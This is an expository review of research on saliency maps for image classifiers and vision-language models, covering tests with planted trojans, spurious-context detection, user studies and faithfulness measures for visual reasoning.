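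### Why searching is harder than confirming

An engineer who suspects that the model relies on a tag can choose X-rays that have one, make saliency maps for the class linked to it and look at the corner where the tag appears. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across a tagged image by chance. If 2% of the X-rays have the tag, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. Even if the tag does appear, the engineer may be looking at a map for the wrong class.

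False alarms also matter more in a search. A method that highlights an irrelevant feature one time in ten may be acceptable for checking a single tag. But an engineer who considers 50 irrelevant features would get about five false leads, and the one real cue may not stand out among them.

Diffuse cues are even harder to detect. On blurred backgrounds, all four methods scored between 0.13 and 0.35 for finding the known signal. This may be partly because many saliency methods tend to highlight edges, which blurring removes. Even a perfect map would show only that the background matters, not whether the network relied on the blur, the colour of the grass or the scenery.

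The same problem arises when a cue overlaps the object, as a dog's colour does. Sixt and colleagues built a dataset around this problem, with two invented animals made of blocks. The animals differ in leg position, and colour gives an extra clue to the class when the legs are ambiguous. Block shape is also linked to the class but gives no extra clue in those cases. The background is random.

The researchers asked 240 people which features mattered to a network trained on these images, and kept 192 responses after removing those that showed serious misunderstandings. One group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's confidence. Another saw counterfactuals, in which each picture changes gradually as the network's answer changes. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, with the relevant regions highlighted on example images. The table shows the percentage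 of correct answers; guessing would give 50%. The overall figure also includes a question about posture.

| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 |
| Highlighted concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Sixt and colleagues tested highlighted concepts rather than saliency maps, but the two share a weakness. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted, which left colour, shape and legs indistinguishable. Counterfactuals made the colour cue easier to find because they visibly changed the colour. But they also changed the background very slightly, and 12 people wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

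The sorted images are an important baseline because they take almost no effort to make. They did much better than the highlighted concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals overall. A study whose only baseline is the model's predictions could therefore overstate how useful saliency maps are, since a developer can also sort the images and look for a pattern.

### Planted triggers and a blank map

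Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a fault in which a particular trigger causes an unexpected prediction. A smiley-face patch anywhere in a photograph made the classifier predict "bullfrog", and a fork already in the scene could make it predict "cicada". Other trojans responded to the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar-fur texture.

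The researchers gave 16 saliency methods an advantage by applying them to images that already contained a patch trigger. They compared each map with the patch's true outline by averaging the difference over all pixels. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, although often not convincingly. But all except deconvolution nearly always did worse than a blank map.

A saliency map can have a higher average error than a blank map and still make the patch easy to see. The patch covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map that gives the patch a value of 1 and everything else 0.1 shows clearly where the patch is, but its error is about 0.09. A map that marks only one pixel of the patch would have a lower error than the blank map. The result shows that the maps contain a lot of attribution outside the trigger, but not that people would miss the trigger.

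Casper and colleagues instead recommend feature synthesis, which creates images that produce a chosen prediction and so doesn't require a photograph containing the trigger. They showed the output of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, including three developed by members of the team, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. No method reliably revealed the style triggers, so diffuse cues are a problem for synthesis as well as saliency maps. The researchers didn't give people the saliency maps, so the study can't show how much better synthesis works in practice.

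### Can simulated users replace people?

Experiments with people are expensive, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed screening explanations with simulated users, called SimEvals. Each is a separate machine learning model, trained on the information a participant would see and tested on whether it can answer the participant's question. If it can't do so, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

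In one of their tests, the task was to tell whether a classifier's training data contained a planted error, in which the average age replaced the true age of some high earners. The simulated user was right 63% of the time with SHAP explanations of one record, 84% with ten records, and 99.8% with 100. With predictions for 1,000 records but no explanations, it was right only 67% of the time. Among people who saw scatter plots of 1,000 records, the 20 given SHAP explanations were right 67% of the time, and the 20 given only predictions were right 41% of the time.

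These experiments used tabular data, not images, but they suggest that a fault that is nearly invisible in one explanation can become clear across many. They also show that people may miss some of the information in the explanations. The simulated user learned from labelled examples of data with and without the error, so the test measured how well an explanation confirms a known kind of fault, not whether someone would discover a new one.

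### Heat maps with human labels

The best evidence that heat maps can help people find unexpected context comes from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), although its participants were asked a much narrower question. Singla and Feizi started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, because individual units in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units in the last layer before the class scores that contributed most to the prediction. The contribution of unit $j$ to class $i$ is $\bar{r}_j w_{ij}$, where $\bar{r}_j$ is the unit's average activity on images that the network assigns to the class and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting the unit to the class.

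Workers then saw the five images that activated the unit most strongly, along with heat maps of where it was active and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each case. By majority vote, they assigned 160 of the 1,160 units to context, affecting 93 of the 232 classes. One of the units for "band aid" responded to fingers.

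Nobody had to suspect in advance that fingers mattered, and the workers didn't have to decide whether a classifier was fit to sell. They also saw several images of the same pattern together, which made it easier to see what the highlighted regions had in common. But the heat maps weren't always enough. In one case, they covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered images showed that the unit responded to the wires.

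Singla and Feizi also checked the findings without relying on maps, by adding noise to the highlighted regions and measuring how much accuracy ordinary classifiers lost. For "drake", noise in any context region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, whereas noise in any region on the duck lowered it by less than 5%.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers assigned 630 of 5,000 units to context, and 357 classes had at least one context unit. For 15 classes, all five units responded to context. Workers then judged whether each unit's heat maps marked the same thing across a larger set of images. They agreed that the maps did for 96% of the object units and 87% of the context units, so context seems somewhat harder to identify, even with this procedure.

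The labels don't show whether using the context is a mistake. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame can hide a matchstick while still being good evidence that one is there. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race. They also didn't compare workers who saw heat maps with workers who saw only the images, so we don't know how much the maps contributed to the workers' success.

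### Combining maps from many images

Another approach is to summarise maps before anyone looks at them. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups similar LRP maps into clusters, so a person can inspect a few typical examples instead of thousands. This suits a cue that stays in one place, but Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that the clusters mostly reflect position. A watermark that appears in a different corner of each photograph would probably be split across several clusters.

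Their alternative is to divide each image into named segments, such as "mane" or "watermark", and average the attribution within each one. If $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$, the segment's score is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p$$

They then average the scores for each name over many images. In a test with horses and zebras, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs. The watermark's average attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

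Hinns and Martens also trained two networks to recognise actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. The first network's training images showed each action almost entirely in its usual setting, while the second's also included some examples in unusual settings. In the second network, average attribution to the person was higher for all three actions, and attribution to rock, water and sea was generally lower. Comparing the two networks makes the scores easier to interpret, because a score for "rock" means little by itself. The comparison also helps with the false alarms in the 2022 study, if a less biased network is available.

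This method still needs someone, or another model, to name the segments. For one experiment, ChatGPT suggested 12 segments for each class and the researchers edited the list. A tag missing from the list gets no score, and a blur has no segment of its own. Dividing by area also makes large backgrounds look less important. If a background fills 70% of an image and receives half of the attribution, its average attribution per pixel is less than half the object's. Hinns and Martens demonstrated the tables on examples but did not test whether they help people find a bias.

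### When have maps helped?

Maps have been most useful when the cue was visible and had a region of its own, and when people compared several images or answered a specific question about what the map highlighted. The snow behind the wolves and the fingers beside the plasters were cues of this kind, unlike blur, colour and image style. Medical images are also difficult for laypeople, who can't easily tell whether a highlighted patch of bone is relevant. The tag in the hand and knee X-rays was easier to judge, but the maps highlighted it for normal networks too.

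Once someone suspects that a model relies on a cue, changing the cue is usually a better test than making another map. An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can add it to X-rays that lack it, cover it where it appears, and count how often the prediction changes. Saliency maps are therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to test. If a map suggests the wrong cue, the engineer runs only one extra test, but an ordinary-looking map is not evidence that the model is free of bias.

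## How are these tests applied to vision-language models?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a question, and writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Each token depends on the image $x$, the question $q$ and the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every token of the reply can therefore have its own saliency map, and an object's context now includes words as well as its surroundings.

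A vision-language model can use the text in place of the image. After writing "the tennis player swings her", for example, it is very likely to write "racket" next, whether or not a racket is visible. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) notes that these models can keep much of their benchmark accuracy without any image. But in its own tests, language patterns were not the main reason that models gave objects attributes they didn't have. A model's leaning towards "yes" without the real image predicted its mistakes about colour but not about material.

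### A map for one word

The simplest approach is to treat one token's score as a class score and apply an existing saliency method. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) argues that methods built for classifiers are hard to adapt to models that write one token at a time. It introduces EAGLE, which maps any chosen set of tokens without access to the model's internal workings. EAGLE also estimates whether each token depends more on language patterns or on the image. A saliency map alone can't show this, because it only divides whatever influence the image had among parts of the image.

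Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use a fast method that needs no gradients or altered images. The model turns the image into a series of visual tokens, roughly one per patch. At each layer, several attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the representation that will produce the next word. The direct contribution of token $p$ to the score of word $w$ is

$$c_p(w) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \alpha_{j,p}^{l}\; e_w^{\top} W_{o,j}^{l} W_{v,j}^{l} h_p^{l-1}$$

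Here $\alpha_{j,p}^{l}$ is the attention that head $j$ in layer $l$ gives to token $p$, and $h_p^{l-1}$ is that token's representation from the layer below. The matrices $W$ belong to the head, and $e_w$ converts the result into a score for $w$. The map shows the positive contributions of the visual tokens, arranged by position.

The formula leaves out the image's indirect contributions. If information about a tennis court passes from the image to the word "sport" in the question, and from there to the reply, the formula attributes it to the question. Gong and colleagues concede that slower methods may be more faithful, but cite earlier findings that indirect contributions are small. The formula may also attribute information to the wrong part of the image, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. The token at the racket's position, for example, may carry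 information about the court around it.

For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Gong and colleagues multiply the attention between image and reasoning by the attention between reasoning and answer. The resulting map covers only the visual information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning.

### Deletion and insertion with a fixed reply

If part of the image is hidden and the model writes a new reply, that reply may not contain the word under study. Researchers therefore keep the original reply and measure the probability the model assigns to it given the altered image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) does this for single object words in captions, such as "umbrella", and reports results with 10, 20 and 30% of the pixels masked, because larger masks distort the image more. *Tracing the Evidence*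 (2026) uses two tests for reasoning models. One blurs only image regions, and the other also replaces words in the question with a blank padding token.

Both versions leave the reply in place, so they can miss a substitute dependency. In the tennis example, hiding the racket hardly lowers the probability of "racket", because the words "tennis player swings her" are still there. A map that correctly highlights the racket could therefore get a poor deletion score.

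Gong and colleagues partly allow for this by rescaling the reply's log-likelihood, so that 0 is its value with a blank image and 100 its value with the original. This subtracts what the words can predict without the image. They tested 1,000 images from a captioning dataset on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and TAM was designed for models that write text:

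| Method | Deletion, 5% of pixels | Deletion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 82.4 | 78.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| Attention Rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | −0.1 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Gong and colleagues | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 45.2 |

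Their method did best on deletion, where lower is better. On insertion, it was well behind TAM at 15% and about level with two other methods at 30%. On another dataset, AttnLRP had a better deletion score than their method at 30% (44.6 against 49.2). The comparison doesn't include a random order or an edge detector as a baseline, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much better any of them is than a map that ignores the model.

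### Rewarding a model for its maps

Gong and colleagues built their fast method so that they could use it in training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models by reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions about images, each with a box around the region that matters for the answer. For each question, the model writes eight replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply gets 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for the right format, and a fraction of a point equal to the share of its saliency map that falls inside the box.

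After training, the 7B model's average share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and its pointing game score rose from 24.5% to 38.6%. But a comparison model trained without the saliency reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so more than half of each gain may have come from the rest of the training. Across nine benchmarks, the saliency reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points over training without it. About half of that increase came from one of them, SalBench, in which the model has to find the odd one out in a picture.

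Gong and colleagues describe the result as more faithful reasoning, but matching human boxes tests plausibility. The model can earn the reward by relying more on the marked region, but it could also do so by sending background information through the indirect routes that the map leaves out. Distinguishing the two would require deletion and insertion scores from before and after training, but the scores in the table come from a model without this training. The user study also measured plausibility, because its 12 volunteers judged whether the maps were coherent and relevant. Their average rating across ten examples rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

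The best evidence of a real change is a test in which the researchers added noise to either the foreground or the background, at two strengths. They report that the trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the foreground was noisy, and less when the background was. Their figures don't support the second claim:

- **Original model:** 70.8% accurate on clean images, with losses of 6.9, 10.0, 15.4 and 20.3 points in the four noise conditions.
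- **Trained model:** 74.4% accurate on clean images, with losses of 8.0, 16.4, 15.4 and 25.5 points in the same conditions.

The trained model lost at least as much accuracy as the original in every noisy condition. It was more accurate than the original in two of them, but it had been 3.6 points more accurate without noise. If the two conditions where its loss exceeded the original's the most (by 6.4 and 5.2 points) are the ones with noise in the foreground, the training made the model rely more on the foreground without making it rely less on the background.

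### What happens to legitimate context?

A model can still be rewarded for using context. A correct answer with 20% of its map in the box gets 2.2 points, while a wrong answer with 90% gets 1.9. But between two correct answers, the one with more of its map in the box always gets more points. If the question is whether someone is a rider and the box contains only the person, training will favour replies whose maps leave out the motorbike, even though the answer depends on it.

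How much this matters depends on how people draw the boxes. A box marks what is relevant to the question, so it can include scenery when the question is about scenery. Some evidence also suggests that the harm is not serious. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 56.9% on 500 questions that require combining several regions of an image, although this compares the original model with one that had all the extra training, not just the saliency reward.

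Art is a harder case because painters identify saints by objects such as a lily or an ointment jar. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven saliency methods on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The best method matched 52% of the boxes in one collection and 29% in another, under a lenient standard (an intersection over union of at least 0.3). A map for a saint's name counts as a miss if it highlights the lily instead of the figure, even though the lily may be good evidence of who the figure is.

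### Do models use the regions they zoom in on?

Some models crop and enlarge part of the image, then add the crop to their written reasoning. A reader may take the crop, like a saliency map, as the evidence for the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crop is that evidence.

In one test, they replaced each crop with a different part of the image that barely overlapped it. In another, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning. They also gave the crops to GPT-4o as a judge. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and sufficient if the judge can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. The results below are for V* Bench, which asks about small details in large images. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the third model, SCCM, is their own:

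| Model | Accuracy | Change after a mistake in the text | Change after a wrong crop | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0 | −13.1 | −1.0 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4 | −8.2 | −1.6 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| SCCM | 91.1 | −17.8 | −3.7 | 61.3 | 75.9 |

Giving DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner the wrong crop made no significant difference on this benchmark or a second one. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. The crop does seem to be a poor guide to what produced the answer, but the model still has the full image when it answers and may get the same information from it. If so, replacing the crop would change little even if the answer depended heavily on what the model saw.

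The two interventions are also unequal. GPT-4o had to insert a wrong option from the question, such as the wrong colour, so the altered text supported a particular wrong answer, while the wrong crop usually only lacked the right evidence. A crop of the same object in the wrong colour would match the altered text more closely.

Liu and colleagues trained SCCM by rewarding small crops that let another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answer the question. The sufficiency score measures almost the same thing, so SCCM's high score is unsurprising. The larger effect of a wrong crop is more informative, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the crop with noise (−3.1 points) or masked the relevant object within it (−2.6). Without the reward for small crops, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice.

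GPT-4o rated 76% of DeepEyes's crops as relevant for questions about one object, but only 10% for questions about how two objects are related. The crops covered less than 1% of the image on average, too little to show two objects that are far apart. A crop of one object may still be part of the evidence, but it fails a test that requires the crop to support the whole answer.

The judge is also less reliable on these questions. Overall, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on about 90% of judgements for V* Bench. But it rated 55% of SCCM's crops for relation questions as sufficient, compared with 38% for the annotators and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a replacement judge. The average ranking of the three models stayed the same with every judge. Even a perfect judge could assess only what a crop contains, so the interventions are still needed to test whether the model used it.

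### Maps for things that are not there

CLIP can also produce a map for something absent from the image. Given a photograph of a dog and the prompt "cat", many saliency methods highlight the dog. *Disentangling Hallucinations* traces this to the way CLIP represents text as vectors. Vectors for different things share directions, and the average similarity between the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.59 on a scale where unrelated directions would give 0. If the map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for an absent thing $B$ in an image of $A$ is

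$$V_B = \cos\theta_{AB}\, V_A + V_{B \perp A}$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two text vectors and $V_{B \perp A}$ is the map for the part of $B$ that has nothing in common with $A$. With a similarity of 0.6, the "cat" map contains 60% of the "dog" map. Real methods are only approximately linear, and similarity between names explained just 3 to 12% of the variation in how much the maps highlighted for absent things.

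The proposed remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes from the prompt's vector whatever it shares with a list of related terms. Averaged over nine combinations of model and method, the map's overlap with the object in the image rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for correct prompts. For prompts naming absent things, it barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%. The remedy therefore widened the gap by improving the maps for correct prompts, without reducing the overlap for absent things.

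A map that highlights the dog for "cat" can be faithful, because it should show the dog if the dog raises the image's "cat" score. The remedy answers a narrower question, closer to "why cat rather than similar things?" It could also hide real reliance on context, because the main list includes 15 things that often appear in the same scene. If CLIP recognises a racket partly by the court, removing "tennis court" from the prompt may remove the court from the map. But when the researchers ran deletion and insertion with the original prompts, the new maps did about as well as the old ones or better.

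Their study with 200 people tested five saliency methods, with and without the remedy, on 50 photographs that each contained at least two objects. Each person saw 31 maps and chose whether each map was for the first object, the second object or neither. The remedy significantly improved their accuracy, confidence and trust, but the choice of saliency method accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy as the remedy did. The list of related terms contained only the two objects in the photograph and one absent object, so the remedy was tuned to separate almost exactly the options people had to choose from. The remedy may help people less when nobody knows in advance which things the map might confuse.

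Most of these experiments used models that don't generate text. The one test involving a model that does, LLaVA-1.5, used only its vision encoder. The remedy raised the combined score for present and absent things from 73.7 to 73.9.

### Missing tests

A brief literature search found no randomisation test of saliency maps for vision-language models that write text. The procedure that *Playing the network backward* applied to image classifiers could work for these models if the experimenter kept the reply fixed and compared maps for the same word before and after randomisation. Randomising the vision encoder and the language model separately would also show which of them a map depends on.

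The search found no background-swap test of these maps either, only tests of the models themselves. In an example from *SpurLens* (2025), recognition accuracy fell to 83% when an object appeared in an unusual setting such as a warehouse. The vision encoder showed similar biases on its own, so the language model is not the only source of the problem. To test the maps, an experimenter could paste the same object onto several backgrounds and ask the same question each time. The maps should highlight the background more when changing it alters the probability of the answer. Asking the question with a blank image would show how much of that probability comes from the words alone.
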